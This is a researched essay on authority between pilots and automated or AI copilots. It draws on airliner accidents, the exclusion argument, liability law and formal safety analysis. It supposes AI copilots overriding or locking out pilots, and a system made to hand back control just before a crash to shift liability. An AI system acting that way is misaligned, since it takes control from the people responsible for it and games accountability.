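All the systems in service that stay engaged or take control let the pilot overrule them. Pilots need that power when the automation is wrong. Airliners have crashed because their crews could not stop the automation or did not know how, and others have crashed because nobody could stop the pilot.

### Nagoya, 1994

On the night of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with 271 people aboard. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the throttles that starts a go-around by raising the thrust and putting the automation into a climbing mode. The crew then had little time, according to the timings in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

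The captain noticed that the mode had changed and told the first officer to disengage it and return to the descent path. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, both autopilots came on, still in go-around mode. On the cockpit recording, neither pilot mentions wanting them. The autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer, following the captain's instructions, pushed the control column forward to descend.

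The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the horizontal stabiliser in front of them, which has about three times their area. As the first officer pushed the column to lower the nose, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise it, and within 18 seconds the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. He tried the switch that normally adjusts the stabiliser, but it didn't work while the autopilot was on. The autopilots disengaged about 30 seconds after they came on, and the stabiliser stayed where they had left it.

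The captain took over at about 510 feet without knowing this, and could not get the nose down even with the column fully forward. Stall-protection software had meanwhile added thrust, which pushes the nose up on an aircraft with engines under its wings. Nine seconds later he abandoned the landing and added more power. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled at around 1,730 feet. It crashed beside the runway, and only seven people survived.

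The FAA's case study of the accident, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, explains why pushing on the column didn't work. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force did. The pilot could overpower the autopilot's elevator commands but could not cancel its stabiliser commands. The operating manual said this override was there to "protect the pilot against AP abnormal behavior", and warned that using it could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim.

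Airbus knew about the problem. Crews had struggled against the autopilot in similar ways in 1985, in 1989 near Helsinki and in 1991 near Moscow, where an A310 pitched up to 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force in go-around mode above 400 feet. The aircraft at Nagoya was above that height throughout the struggle, so the modification would probably have ended it. But Airbus had only recommended the change, and China Airlines chose to wait until the computers needed repair.

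An override can also release too little of the automation without the crew noticing. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a 2019 article on the British government's website, describes the loss of an Aeroflot A310 in 1994, when a captain let his children sit at the controls. According to the article, one child held enough force on the column for 30 seconds that the autopilot released the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, but kept the other controls. The only signal was a silent light, which the pilots apparently missed. Everyone on board died. An override that releases the whole task, with an audible announcement, would avoid both this confusion and the one at Nagoya.

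### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people aboard died, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed the nose down on both flights. Boeing had added it to adjust the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high. It relied on a single sensor for that angle. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor's reading differed from the right's by about 21 degrees, so MCAS responded to a high angle of attack that did not exist. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

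In principle, the pilots had the final say. They could use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's trim motor, as another crew had done to stop the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. But neither the flight manual nor the training covered MCAS, and the crew of Flight 610 were also dealing with several other alerts and repeated radio calls. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the investigators also faulted the reliance on one sensor.

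By the time of the Ethiopian accident, regulators had told airlines to give pilots instructions for this failure. The crew cut the power to the trim motor, but this override was not enough. The aircraft was so fast and so badly out of trim that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in this. The Ethiopian final report, which Flightradar24 quotes, gives MCAS and its false input as the probable cause. AIN (2022) reports that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's "inadequate use of manual electric trim" and poor management of thrust. The NTSB also said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. These accounts are compatible as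 descriptions of what happened, because a better response might have saved the aircraft, and a software fault made that response necessary.

### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door, and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot began the descent, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. BEA, which investigated the crash, concluded that the copilot had acted deliberately. In 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight also locked out his colleague and flew the aircraft into the ground, killing 33 people.

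The cockpit door shows how hard it is to guard against threats from both outside and inside the cockpit. Airlines strengthened these doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In case the pilots passed out, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code that opened the door after a short delay. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so the designers gave the final say to whoever was inside by letting them refuse entry. This allowed the Germanwings copilot to lock out his captain.

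A pilot can also endanger an aircraft without meaning to. Alves and colleagues imagine that the pilot flying has a seizure and kicks one of the rudder pedals as far as it will go. They want an AI copilot to respond as follows:

1. Promptly detect the strange input and investigate it.
2. Establish, with acceptable certainty, that the pilot is incapacitated.
3. Take over the primary flight controls.
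4. Tell the pilot that it is taking control, and repeat this until the pilot acknowledges it.
5. If appropriate, alert the ground and other aircraft.
6. Watch for further inputs or requests for control, and establish that the pilot is competent before giving control back.

They also ask how designers could keep such a system from wrongly classifying a pilot as "failed" or "malicious".

### The exclusion argument

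Right after this example, Alves and colleagues argue that a system designed to protect the aircraft from a malicious crew cannot also let the crew override some of the system's own failures. They extend this to a crew whose incapacity looks like malice, and allow no exceptions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Designers must settle who has the final say before a situation arises. Otherwise nobody has the authority to decide what the situation is or which rules apply.
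2. Only one party can have the final say in any situation.
3. To stop a malicious crew, that party must not be the crew.
4. To let the crew override a faulty machine, that party must be the crew.

The conclusion is that designers have to choose. The table shows what each choice costs.

| Situation | The pilot has the final say | The machine has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Sound pilot, faulty machine | The pilot corrects the machine | The machine blocks the correction |
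| Dangerous pilot, sound machine | The pilot can crash the aircraft | The machine keeps the aircraft safe |

The argument also depends on the machine being unable to tell these situations apart, an assumption that Alves and colleagues do not list. The machine may calculate that a pilot is about to crash because the pilot is dangerous, or because a false reading makes a sound pilot appear so. If everything the machine can detect is identical in both cases, any rule its designers write will produce the same response, which will be wrong in one of them.

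Often, though, the evidence does differ between such cases. On the Germanwings flight, a terrain map and the aircraft's position were enough to show that 100 feet was far below the mountains. On the Lion Air flight, the two angle-of-attack sensors gave conflicting readings. A machine that refused a pilot's command only when independent sources all indicated danger could have refused the Germanwings copilot and yielded to the Lion Air crew. The exclusion argument is sound for cases the evidence can't distinguish, but it doesn't justify a rule with "no exceptions."

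A design like this would still make mistakes. Several sensors can share a fault, and a pilot with a fire on board may have a good reason to descend towards ground that the machine classifies as unsuitable for landing. Deliberate crashes are so rare that even infrequent mistakes could kill more people than the system saves. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 100 million, and the machine could prevent all of these crashes. If one in ten wrongful lockouts killed everyone on board, wrongful lockouts would have to be rarer than one in ten million flights for the system to save lives overall. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that designers should not let a machine lock out pilots on a general suspicion of malice.

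### Delays, arbiters and limited authority

A two-step override works well against seizures. Someone having a seizure may kick a pedal but is unlikely to lift a guard and then press the button under it, which a healthy pilot can do in a second or two. A malicious pilot can do it just as quickly, so the override protects against involuntary actions but not deliberate harm.

A delayed override makes the pilot wait, which gives other people time to respond. During the ten-minute Germanwings descent, a minute's delay would have done no harm, although somebody would still have had to stop the copilot in that time. At Nagoya, the stabiliser moved almost to its limit in 18 seconds, so a crew that had to wait 20 seconds to disconnect the autopilot would have taken over an aircraft they could barely control. Designers could shorten the delay when danger is close, but a faulty machine may not detect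 the danger.

An arbiter on the ground could settle a dispute between the pilot and the machine. Alves and colleagues mention an authority outside the aircraft as one possible holder of the final say. This can protect against both a malicious pilot and a faulty machine if the arbiter has reliable information and enough time. The second premise still applies, because the final say has only moved to the ground. Designers also have to decide who has the final say if the data link fails, and to protect the link from attackers and the aircraft from a malicious arbiter.

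Limiting the authority of both the pilots and the automation reduces the damage either can do. After the two accidents, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes high, and never to move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. These changes make a faulty system much less dangerous without adding a switch for the pilots. Designers could also limit the pilots' authority by making the autopilot unable to descend to a selected altitude below the terrain. This would not require assessing a pilot's state of mind. It would have blocked the method the Germanwings copilot used, though he could have disconnected the autopilot and flown down by hand.

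Alves and colleagues might reply that somebody still has to decide when a limit applies, and that whoever decides has the final say. For the altitude limit, the designers made that decision years before the flight. They could base it on evidence from a source that neither the pilot nor the AI copilot can alter, such as a separate terrain computer. A rule would then have the final say, and regulators could inspect it in advance, although the designers could not have foreseen every reason for breaking it.

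### Does the seizure procedure fit the claim?

By the exclusion argument, the seizure procedure gives the machine the final say. The machine decides that the pilot is incapacitated, takes control, and judges whether the pilot is competent enough to have it back. Suppose the pilot is healthy and a faulty sensor has reported a rudder pedal kick that never happened. The pilot would have to pass the machine's test before correcting its mistake. If the fault also affected the test, the pilot might never regain control.

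But Alves and colleagues also want pilots to be able to override the AI copilot, and would let only a human override an alarm from the safe-flight monitor. A design can't always allow these overrides and also follow the seizure procedure. Since Alves and colleagues leave the question of overrides open, the procedure may be better seen as one option than as a finished design.

Replacing the competence test with a two-step override would remove most of the conflict. The machine would take control after the kick, and a pilot who was well enough could take it back with two deliberate actions. This design would handle both a seizure and a false report of one, but it could not stop malice. It would also fail if the pilot was confused, perhaps from lack of oxygen, but could still perform the two actions. To reduce that risk, the machine could prompt the pilot for a simple response before returning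 control, as long as the pilot could bypass the prompt.

### Lockouts and hard limits

Designers can make a lockout easy or hard to get past, as with protections against exceeding an aircraft's limits. With a soft limit, the controls get heavier or a warning sounds, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go further. Boeing uses soft limits on fly-by-wire airliners such as the 777. Airbus uses hard limits, so in normal control law the software keeps bank angle and angle of attack within set limits however far the pilot moves the stick.

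With a hard limit, a frightened pilot can make a large input without stalling the aircraft. Air France 447 stalled only after its computers had dropped this protection. A soft limit lets the pilot override the software, which matters if its data is false or if the pilot needs to strain the aircraft to avoid hitting something.

In 2008, a data unit on a Qantas A330 flying off Western Australia sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight control computers. The computers processed them as valid, and the aircraft pitched down abruptly twice, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first.

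Pilots can usually disable even a hard limit. In 2014, European regulators told Airbus crews that if frozen sensors made the protection push the nose down, they should switch off two of the three air data computers, which removes the protection. The hard limit is therefore a lockout with an awkward release. A release is useful only if pilots can remember it in a dive, so designers should put it within reach and airlines should train pilots to use it.

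Neither kind of limit would have stopped the Germanwings copilot, because both guard against stalling or overstressing the aircraft, and his descent did neither. Preventing a pilot from flying smoothly into a mountain requires automation that can control the aircraft's path. The fighter system Auto GCAS can do this, but the pilot can override it.

An AI copilot could use different barriers for different actions. A pilot should be able to stop an unexpected turn at once, because a mistaken interruption does little harm. Shutting down the only working engine could require confirmation, since pilots have shut down the wrong engine before and a delay of a few seconds usually matters little. A barrier with no release is hardest to justify, because the machine would have to be right in every situation its designers did not foresee.

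### What the law and the FAA say about responsibility

A machine can't take the "final responsibility for safety" that Alves and colleagues assign to it, at least in the sense of answering for the result. It has no licence to lose and no money to compensate anyone.

Under American law the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as ..." the operation of the aircraft. An automated system that locked the pilot out of the controls would remove that authority but could leave the pilot responsible for the flight.

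A lone pilot who was asleep would be in a similar position. Captains already rest on long flights and remain in command, but they leave the aircraft with another licensed pilot, who can also be held to account. A captain who left the aircraft with an AI copilot could reasonably be blamed for going to sleep in bad weather or ignoring a known fault, but blaming the captain for an error the machine made an hour later would be much harder to justify.

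The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* rules out treating AI as a person under its guiding principle "Avoid Personification", which the agency repeated in slides from September 2024 (FAA, 2024). The roadmap states that AI cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management, though it can perform autopilot functions and affect the crew's responsibilities. AI may control certain flight functions but "is not accountable for anything". Its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

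The FAA gives two main reasons not to personify software. First, doing so makes it unclear who is responsible for safe operation. When automation takes over a task from people, responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer, who must separate the responsibilities of people from the requirements for systems. Second, software fails differently from people. Pilots have to understand its modes and malfunctions, and may misjudge them if they think of it as another human with whom they can "reason or negotiate".

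The point about responsibility is persuasive, and Alves and colleagues could accept it by rewording their demand. The system would be required to keep the aircraft safe when no pilot could, and its maker would be responsible for meeting that requirement. The disagreement over negotiation is more substantial, because Alves and colleagues want a machine that can question a pilot's decision and take advice. A language model can hold such a conversation today, but if other software moves the controls, the model's explanation may not match what the aircraft does next. The FAA's warning still applies to that mismatch, but it is not a reason to forbid two-way communication.

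Aviation Week's opinion piece *AI Cannot Replace Human Responsibility In Aviation* points out that FAA standards for uncrewed aircraft still put human responsibility first.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. Her examples include the crash of Air France 447.

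Accounts of Nagoya can shift the emphasis towards the crew. The FAA writes that the Japanese investigation "focused primarily on flight crew error", while FlightGlobal reported that it blamed both Airbus and China Airlines. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causal factors. Seven concern what the pilots did or understood, but two of those also involve faults in the design of the go lever and the wording of the manual. The other five concern the aircraft's behaviour, its lack of a warning, and the modification that Airbus had not made mandatory and China Airlines had not installed.

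Some criticism of pilots is fair and does not make them a moral crumple zone. The Nagoya crew could have disconnected the autopilot, and a Lion Air crew stopped the fault that destroyed the same aircraft the next day. It is fairer to judge pilots by what a properly trained pilot could have been expected to do with the information and time available. The crew of Lion Air 610 had poor information about MCAS, and Boeing controlled that information.

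Safety is another argument for keeping some responsibility with pilots. In the simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. But instructions meant to make them feel accountable did not help. A threat of punishment might not help either, and it might make pilots less willing to report mistakes.

### Moving liability to makers and operators

Manufacturers know more than pilots do about how their systems fail, and they can correct a fault across a whole fleet. But according to the article on the British government's website, a single software error can also reach every aircraft in a fleet at once, whereas a pilot's error usually affects one flight. Manufacturers that have to pay for such errors have a reason to find them early.

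The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also doubted that routine training could prepare crews for every rare interaction with the automation. It wanted Airbus and the French authorities to review the design in light of how people behave in emergencies. If a design change can fix a problem that training cannot, it makes sense for the designer to bear much of the liability.

Part of this shift has already happened. Under the Montreal Convention, the main treaty on international air travel, airlines must pay compensation for passengers' deaths and injuries in an accident, up to a set limit, even if the airline was not at fault. Families can therefore receive that much without proving whether the pilot or the machine caused the accident. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability to compensate the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, although the NTSB later argued that the crew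 had contributed to the accident.

If a manufacturer is liable whenever its system is in control, it might program the system to hand back control just before a crash, which would defeat the purpose of requiring automation never to give up. Lawmakers could prevent this by also holding the manufacturer liable for the state the aircraft is in when the system hands it back. With learned software, families or airlines may also struggle to prove that a defect caused a bad decision, because the software may not have violated any written requirement.

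Operators have duties that makers cannot perform for them. China Airlines chose when to install the modification that might have prevented the Nagoya accident. An airline with an AI copilot would choose when to update it, how to train pilots for it and which flights to use it on. Responsibility for an accident could reasonably fall on the maker for the design, the airline for postponing an update and the pilot for ignoring a clear warning.

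Dividing responsibility fairly would require a reliable record of who had control at each moment, what information they had, and whether the machine had refused a command. Alves and colleagues propose a log of disagreements for engineers. It could also protect a pilot whom the machine had wrongly overruled, but pilots might use it less if they expected their employer or a prosecutor to read it.

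## Analysing the shared cockpit before it is built

A manufacturer that is responsible for an AI copilot's mistakes will want to find them before the copilot flies. While still designing the system, engineers can work through the dangerous things a crew might do, or describe the crew in a formal language and have a computer check that the crew always follows certain rules. Researchers have tried both methods on small examples of a person and a machine sharing work.

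### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers traditionally ask how the parts of an aircraft can fail. To build a fault tree, they start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how often each part fails, they can estimate how often to expect the accident. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed.

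The autothrottle on Asiana 214 changed mode as designed and the crew did not notice, so there was no broken part to find. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* attributes accidents like this to "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed".

Analysts can include a pilot in a fault tree by assigning the pilot a failure rate, as they would for a valve or a pump. Suppose a pilot forgets the landing gear once in 1,000 landings and an AI copilot once in 10,000. If these omissions are independent, both will happen on the same landing only once in ten million. But if the pilot expects the copilot to lower the gear while the copilot is waiting for the pilot's order, neither will lower it. One in ten million is far too low an estimate when such misunderstandings can occur. Neither has failed in the ordinary sense, because both are following their procedures.

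Official safety assessments consider the crew only in a limited way. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain that analysts must state how they expect pilots to respond to each failure. The standards assume that the aircraft is a tool that pilots are responsible for using safely. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two committees at SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, to address human behaviour in these assessments. A subcommittee has started drafting reports, but the industry has no established document on how to check that pilots will respond as analysts expect.

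### The landing gear, step by step

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They look for commands that would be dangerous to give or to omit, whether or not anything has broken. Alves and colleagues demonstrated the method on one task, lowering the landing gear, and did not intend a complete analysis. The pilot monitoring normally lowers the gear today, but in their example an AI copilot can do it too.

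The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. The losses include a crash or fire on landing, as well as lesser harms such as a go-around that delays the flight and costs the airline money. The hazard "landing gear not deployed before touchdown" can lead to either. If the pilots don't know the gear is up, the aircraft may crash, but if they notice in time, they can go around.

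These losses and hazards are much the same with two human pilots. The AI copilot changes the next step, in which the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information they get back. Alves and colleagues drew one diagram of the cockpit and another of the organisations behind it, including the airline and its training department. Both the pilot and the copilot can command the landing gear to lower, but they have separate lines on the diagram because the pilot presses a button and the copilot sends a message over the aircraft's network.

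The analysts then consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For each way, they write down who gives the command, what is wrong with it, and the circumstances that make it dangerous. In the table, the example of a missing command comes from Alves and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

| What is wrong with the command | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The AI copilot does not command the gear down before touchdown | The aircraft lands on its belly |
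| Giving it is unsafe | The AI copilot commands the gear down while the aircraft is flying too fast | The airflow damages the gear doors |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | After both engines fail, the AI copilot lowers the gear ten miles from the runway | The extra drag brings the aircraft down short of the runway |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A robot copilot lets go of the gear lever before the lever has moved all the way | The gear stays up, although the robot's software records the task as done |

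The circumstances are essential because the same command can be right on one approach and dangerous on another. Lowering the gear ten miles out would just be early on a normal flight, but could be fatal in an airliner that has lost all engine power.

Finally, the analysts try to explain how an unsafe command, or the lack of a necessary one, could have seemed reasonable to the controller at the time. Alves and colleagues suggest that the AI copilot might have learned to lower the gear only under certain conditions, including particular sensor readings. If a sensor has failed, those conditions may never appear to be met. The underlying causes could be that nobody properly tested the sensor's reliability and that the copilot's training did not include such a failure.

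A conventional analysis could have found the failed sensor in this example, though perhaps not the gap in the training. STPA has a clearer advantage when nothing fails. Suppose the airline changes its procedure so that the AI copilot waits for the pilot to call for the gear, but the pilot has not yet heard about the change. An analyst could find this cause by asking why the copilot might not lower the gear, without assuming any fault. The designers could then require the copilot to alert the pilot and ask for an order if the gear is still up below a certain height.

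### What regulators found when they tried it

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on tests in which specialists from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation regulator, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The specialists then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which they had not known about beforehand. They found real flaws that the original teams had missed.

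Keeping the known problems from the participants made this a better test than asking them to explain a famous accident. But it did not measure how many false concerns they would raise about a sound design. Most participants also thought that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but this is weaker evidence because they already knew about the accidents.

The evaluation was not independent of the method's supporters. Thomas wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. About 20 FAA specialists took part, and nobody used STPA on a full certification project. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge these limits of scale and add that a team needs a facilitator, who typically has years of experience with large STPA projects.

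They also say a company that tries a new method and finds a new weakness in its aircraft has little reason to tell a regulator who did not ask for the analysis, because doing so could delay certification. The FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to base a submission on STPA. The participants recommended pilot projects and more training for regulators, and some wanted to require STPA for new technology.

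### Where STPA falls short for a crew

Alves and colleagues concluded that STPA was the best available method for reduced crews, but only with extensions. They wrote that analysts had so far applied it to systems that pair one intelligent controller, a human, with a much simpler automated controller. An AI copilot would have its own picture of the flight, which could differ from the pilot's.

The analysts give the example of a pilot who suspects a failed sensor and moves the landing gear with a manual lever. An AI copilot that trusted the sensor might send the opposite command. The analysts want the copilot to question the pilot instead, but to override a pilot who is incapacitated or malicious. The pilot's command looks the same in the diagram in both cases, so to decide which response is safe, they need to know why the pilot gave it.

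They also need to know what happened beforehand and in what order. Alves and colleagues found that STPA gave little guidance on including such context, and they proposed combining it with simulation. Neogi and colleagues describe a later study that showed what simulation can add. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with five vehicles flying 60 flights. One vehicle had a deteriorating battery and would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

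The researchers varied who had the relevant information and when they checked it. No arrangement detected the battery problem perfectly. Checking took time and required people and machines to exchange more information, so when they were busy, they sometimes put it off until it was too late. Delaying a delivery had immediate consequences, but skipping a check usually did not. A diagram would show only that somebody was supposed to monitor the battery, while the simulation also showed when they would be too busy to do it.

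The results also depend on what the analyst knows. Someone who doesn't know that pilots sometimes lower the gear by hand may never consider the conflict over the sensor. A real aircraft could have hundreds of components on several levels, and Alves and colleagues expect manual analysis to be slow and prone to error, so they recommend automating much of it. They also want analysts to write down the assumptions built into each part of the system about the others, so that missing or contradictory ones are easier to find.

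### Unsafe combinations of actions

Researchers at MIT have extended STPA to teams by examining combinations of actions. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) begins with nine things that team members do together, including sharing authority over a task, transferring it, and keeping their understanding of the situation consistent.

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these in 101 interactions described in aerospace research, both among people and between people and machines. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more of them than systems already in use. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated teamwork than existing safety methods have had to handle.

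To find unsafe combinations, the analysts list who does what. If each of *n* controllers can either take or not take each of *m* actions, the number of combinations is

$$2^{\,n \times m}$$

Suppose a pilot and an AI copilot can each lower or raise the landing gear. These two controllers and two actions give 16 combinations. If neither controller lowers the gear before landing, there is an authority gap. If the pilot lowers it to land while the copilot raises it for a go-around, there is an overlap. Each command is correct for the plan behind it, so an analyst who considered the commands separately might accept both.

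The analysts also compare when the actions start and stop. A pilot may be right to let go of the controls, and the copilot may be right to start flying, but if the pilot lets go first, nobody is flying until the copilot starts. An analyst using ordinary STPA could find this gap by thinking carefully about each action's context, but the extension gives the analyst a list that includes it.

Three controllers with four possible actions have 4,096 combinations, even without considering timing, so the MIT researchers wrote an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. People still have to judge which combinations are dangerous and explain how they could occur.

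Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied the full method, called STPA-Teaming, to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones. The analysis found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, analysed by the person who developed the method, and a second analysis of any kind might also have found something new. A better test would give several teams the same design and the same amount of time, with half using STPA-Teaming and half using ordinary STPA.

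### A pilot and copilot with contracts

STPA can help analysts find a dangerous situation, but it cannot prove that a design avoids it. In the AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems) project, NASA funded the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and others to attempt such proofs for a pilot and an automated copilot.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a copilot for an air taxi. The researchers programmed the copilot with explicit if-then rules, not a neural network, and tested it in a simulator with a model of the AW609 tilt-rotor. Following two principles of crew resource management, it waits for the pilot to acknowledge important information and leaves final decisions to the pilot.

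The copilot handles two unusual situations. In one, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal, and the copilot warns the pilot that the position may be wrong. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pilot abandons the landing. The copilot then suggests another place to land, explains its choice, and offers alternatives if the pilot asks.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a contract for each member of the crew, stating what that member can assume about the information it receives and what it guarantees to do. The copilot guarantees to keep using the current position sensor unless another sensor is reliable and the pilot agrees that the current one is not. The pilot guarantees to answer "agree" or "disagree" when the copilot reports an unreliable sensor.

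No programmer can make a pilot keep this promise, so the researchers put "requirements" in quotation marks when they refer to the pilot. They treat these requirements as expectations to check with real people in a simulator. The cockpit display can enforce some of them, for example by disabling the option to abandon a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

With the contracts written, software can try to prove statements about the whole team. In simplified form, it has to show that

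$$G_{\text{pilot}} \wedge G_{\text{copilot}} \rightarrow P$$

where *G* stands for the guarantees in each contract, ∧ means "and", and *P* is a property the team should have. The proof covers every sequence of events that the model allows, whereas a simulator run covers only one. The model contains what the pilot does but not what the pilot believes, so it avoids the problems of the logic of knowledge and belief. It also can't show why a pilot might reject a warning.

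The researchers proved nine properties. One is that the copilot must not change the active sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Another is that an unreliable sensor can be in use only if the pilot rejected the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable alternative a moment earlier.

Three of the properties rule out having exactly one reliable sensor, because the copilot calls a sensor reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one of the other two. If GPS is close to lidar (which measures distances with a laser), then lidar is also close to GPS, and both count as reliable. Because the copilot checks only whether sensors agree, if two of them share an error, it will call both reliable and reject the third, even if the third is correct.

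### When the pilot rejects a correct warning

An example with invented numbers shows what the proofs do and do not guarantee. Suppose an air taxi is approaching a landing pad using GPS. Its three sensors each measure how far east of the pad's centre the taxi is, and the copilot accepts differences of up to 20 metres.

| Sensor | Position | Difference from the nearest other sensor | Copilot's judgement |
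|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 60 m east | 48 m | Unreliable |
| Lidar | 5 m east | 7 m | Reliable |
| Inertial sensor | 12 m east | 7 m | Reliable |

The copilot warns that GPS is unreliable and recommends lidar. The pilot, who has relied on GPS all day, disagrees, so the copilot keeps using GPS, as its contract requires. If lidar is exactly right, the GPS position is 55 metres too far east. An aircraft that flew until GPS showed it over the pad would be 55 metres west of it, perhaps over a street.

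All nine properties still hold, but they protect the pilot's authority and do not ensure that the position is accurate. The pilot answered the warning, the copilot left the active sensor alone after the pilot disagreed, and an unreliable sensor is in use because the pilot rejected the warning. Two sensors are reliable, which satisfies the rule against having exactly one, and the sensor in use is one of those on board. The other two properties apply only when the pilot accepts the recommendation or the active sensor remains reliable, and neither happened here.

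The same rule could also save the aircraft if lidar and the inertial sensor shared an error and the pilot could see that GPS was right, because it would let the pilot keep the correct position. The proofs apply to both cases because the contracts do not include the aircraft's true position.

To prove something about accuracy, the researchers would need stronger assumptions, such as that at most one sensor is ever wrong and that the pilot always accepts a correct warning. The pilot and copilot would then switch away from a badly wrong GPS reading soon after it appeared. But the assumption about the pilot would rule out the mistake that the designers ought to worry about, which is the pilot rejecting a correct warning. Without that assumption, the copilot would need some power to override the pilot, which could be dangerous when the pilot is right.

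The scenario with the blocked landing pad has a milder safeguard. When the pilot abandons the landing, the copilot's checklist includes a reminder about the unreliable GPS and the corrected position, so the pilot can reconsider. In the invented example, the designers could have the copilot repeat its warning before the final descent, mention the 55-metre difference and suggest looking for the pad, while leaving the decision to the pilot.

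### Checking the copilot's code

The proofs about the team assume that the copilot satisfies its contract. To check this, the researchers built a translator that turns the copilot's rules into a mathematical description that the nuXmv model checker can read. One rule, for instance, selects the take-off action if the aircraft is taking off in vertical flight and the throttle is below 0.9. The model checker can then search for a sequence of events in which the copilot violates a requirement.

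The researchers ran 24 checks on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the abandoned landing. The longest check took 140 steps. They also had to describe how the aircraft responds to its controls, because without this the model checker found sequences in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. The checker also found sequences in which a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. The stationary aircraft is clearly an artefact of an incomplete model. The sensor recovery is more plausible, since GPS reception can come and go between buildings, and designers should be careful about excluding such cases to make a proof succeed.

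Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors that they found by combining these checks with simulation:

| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Copilot's design | It had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", which other software was handling |
| Copilot's design | A condition left out the case of a throttle setting of exactly 0.9, and the throttle could exceed its maximum of 1.0 |
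| Copilot's design | It missed the pilot's choice after an abandoned landing |
| Copilot's design | It did not cancel the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it |
| Copilot's design | It did not check that the new sensor was reliable before recommending a switch |
| Translation | The translator included an internal state that it should have left out |
| Translation | It declared some variables as whole numbers although the program used them as decimals |
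| Copilot's requirements | Misplaced brackets changed how it chose which sensor to recommend |
| Pilot's expected behaviour | The pilot's choice of landing place came one time step too late |

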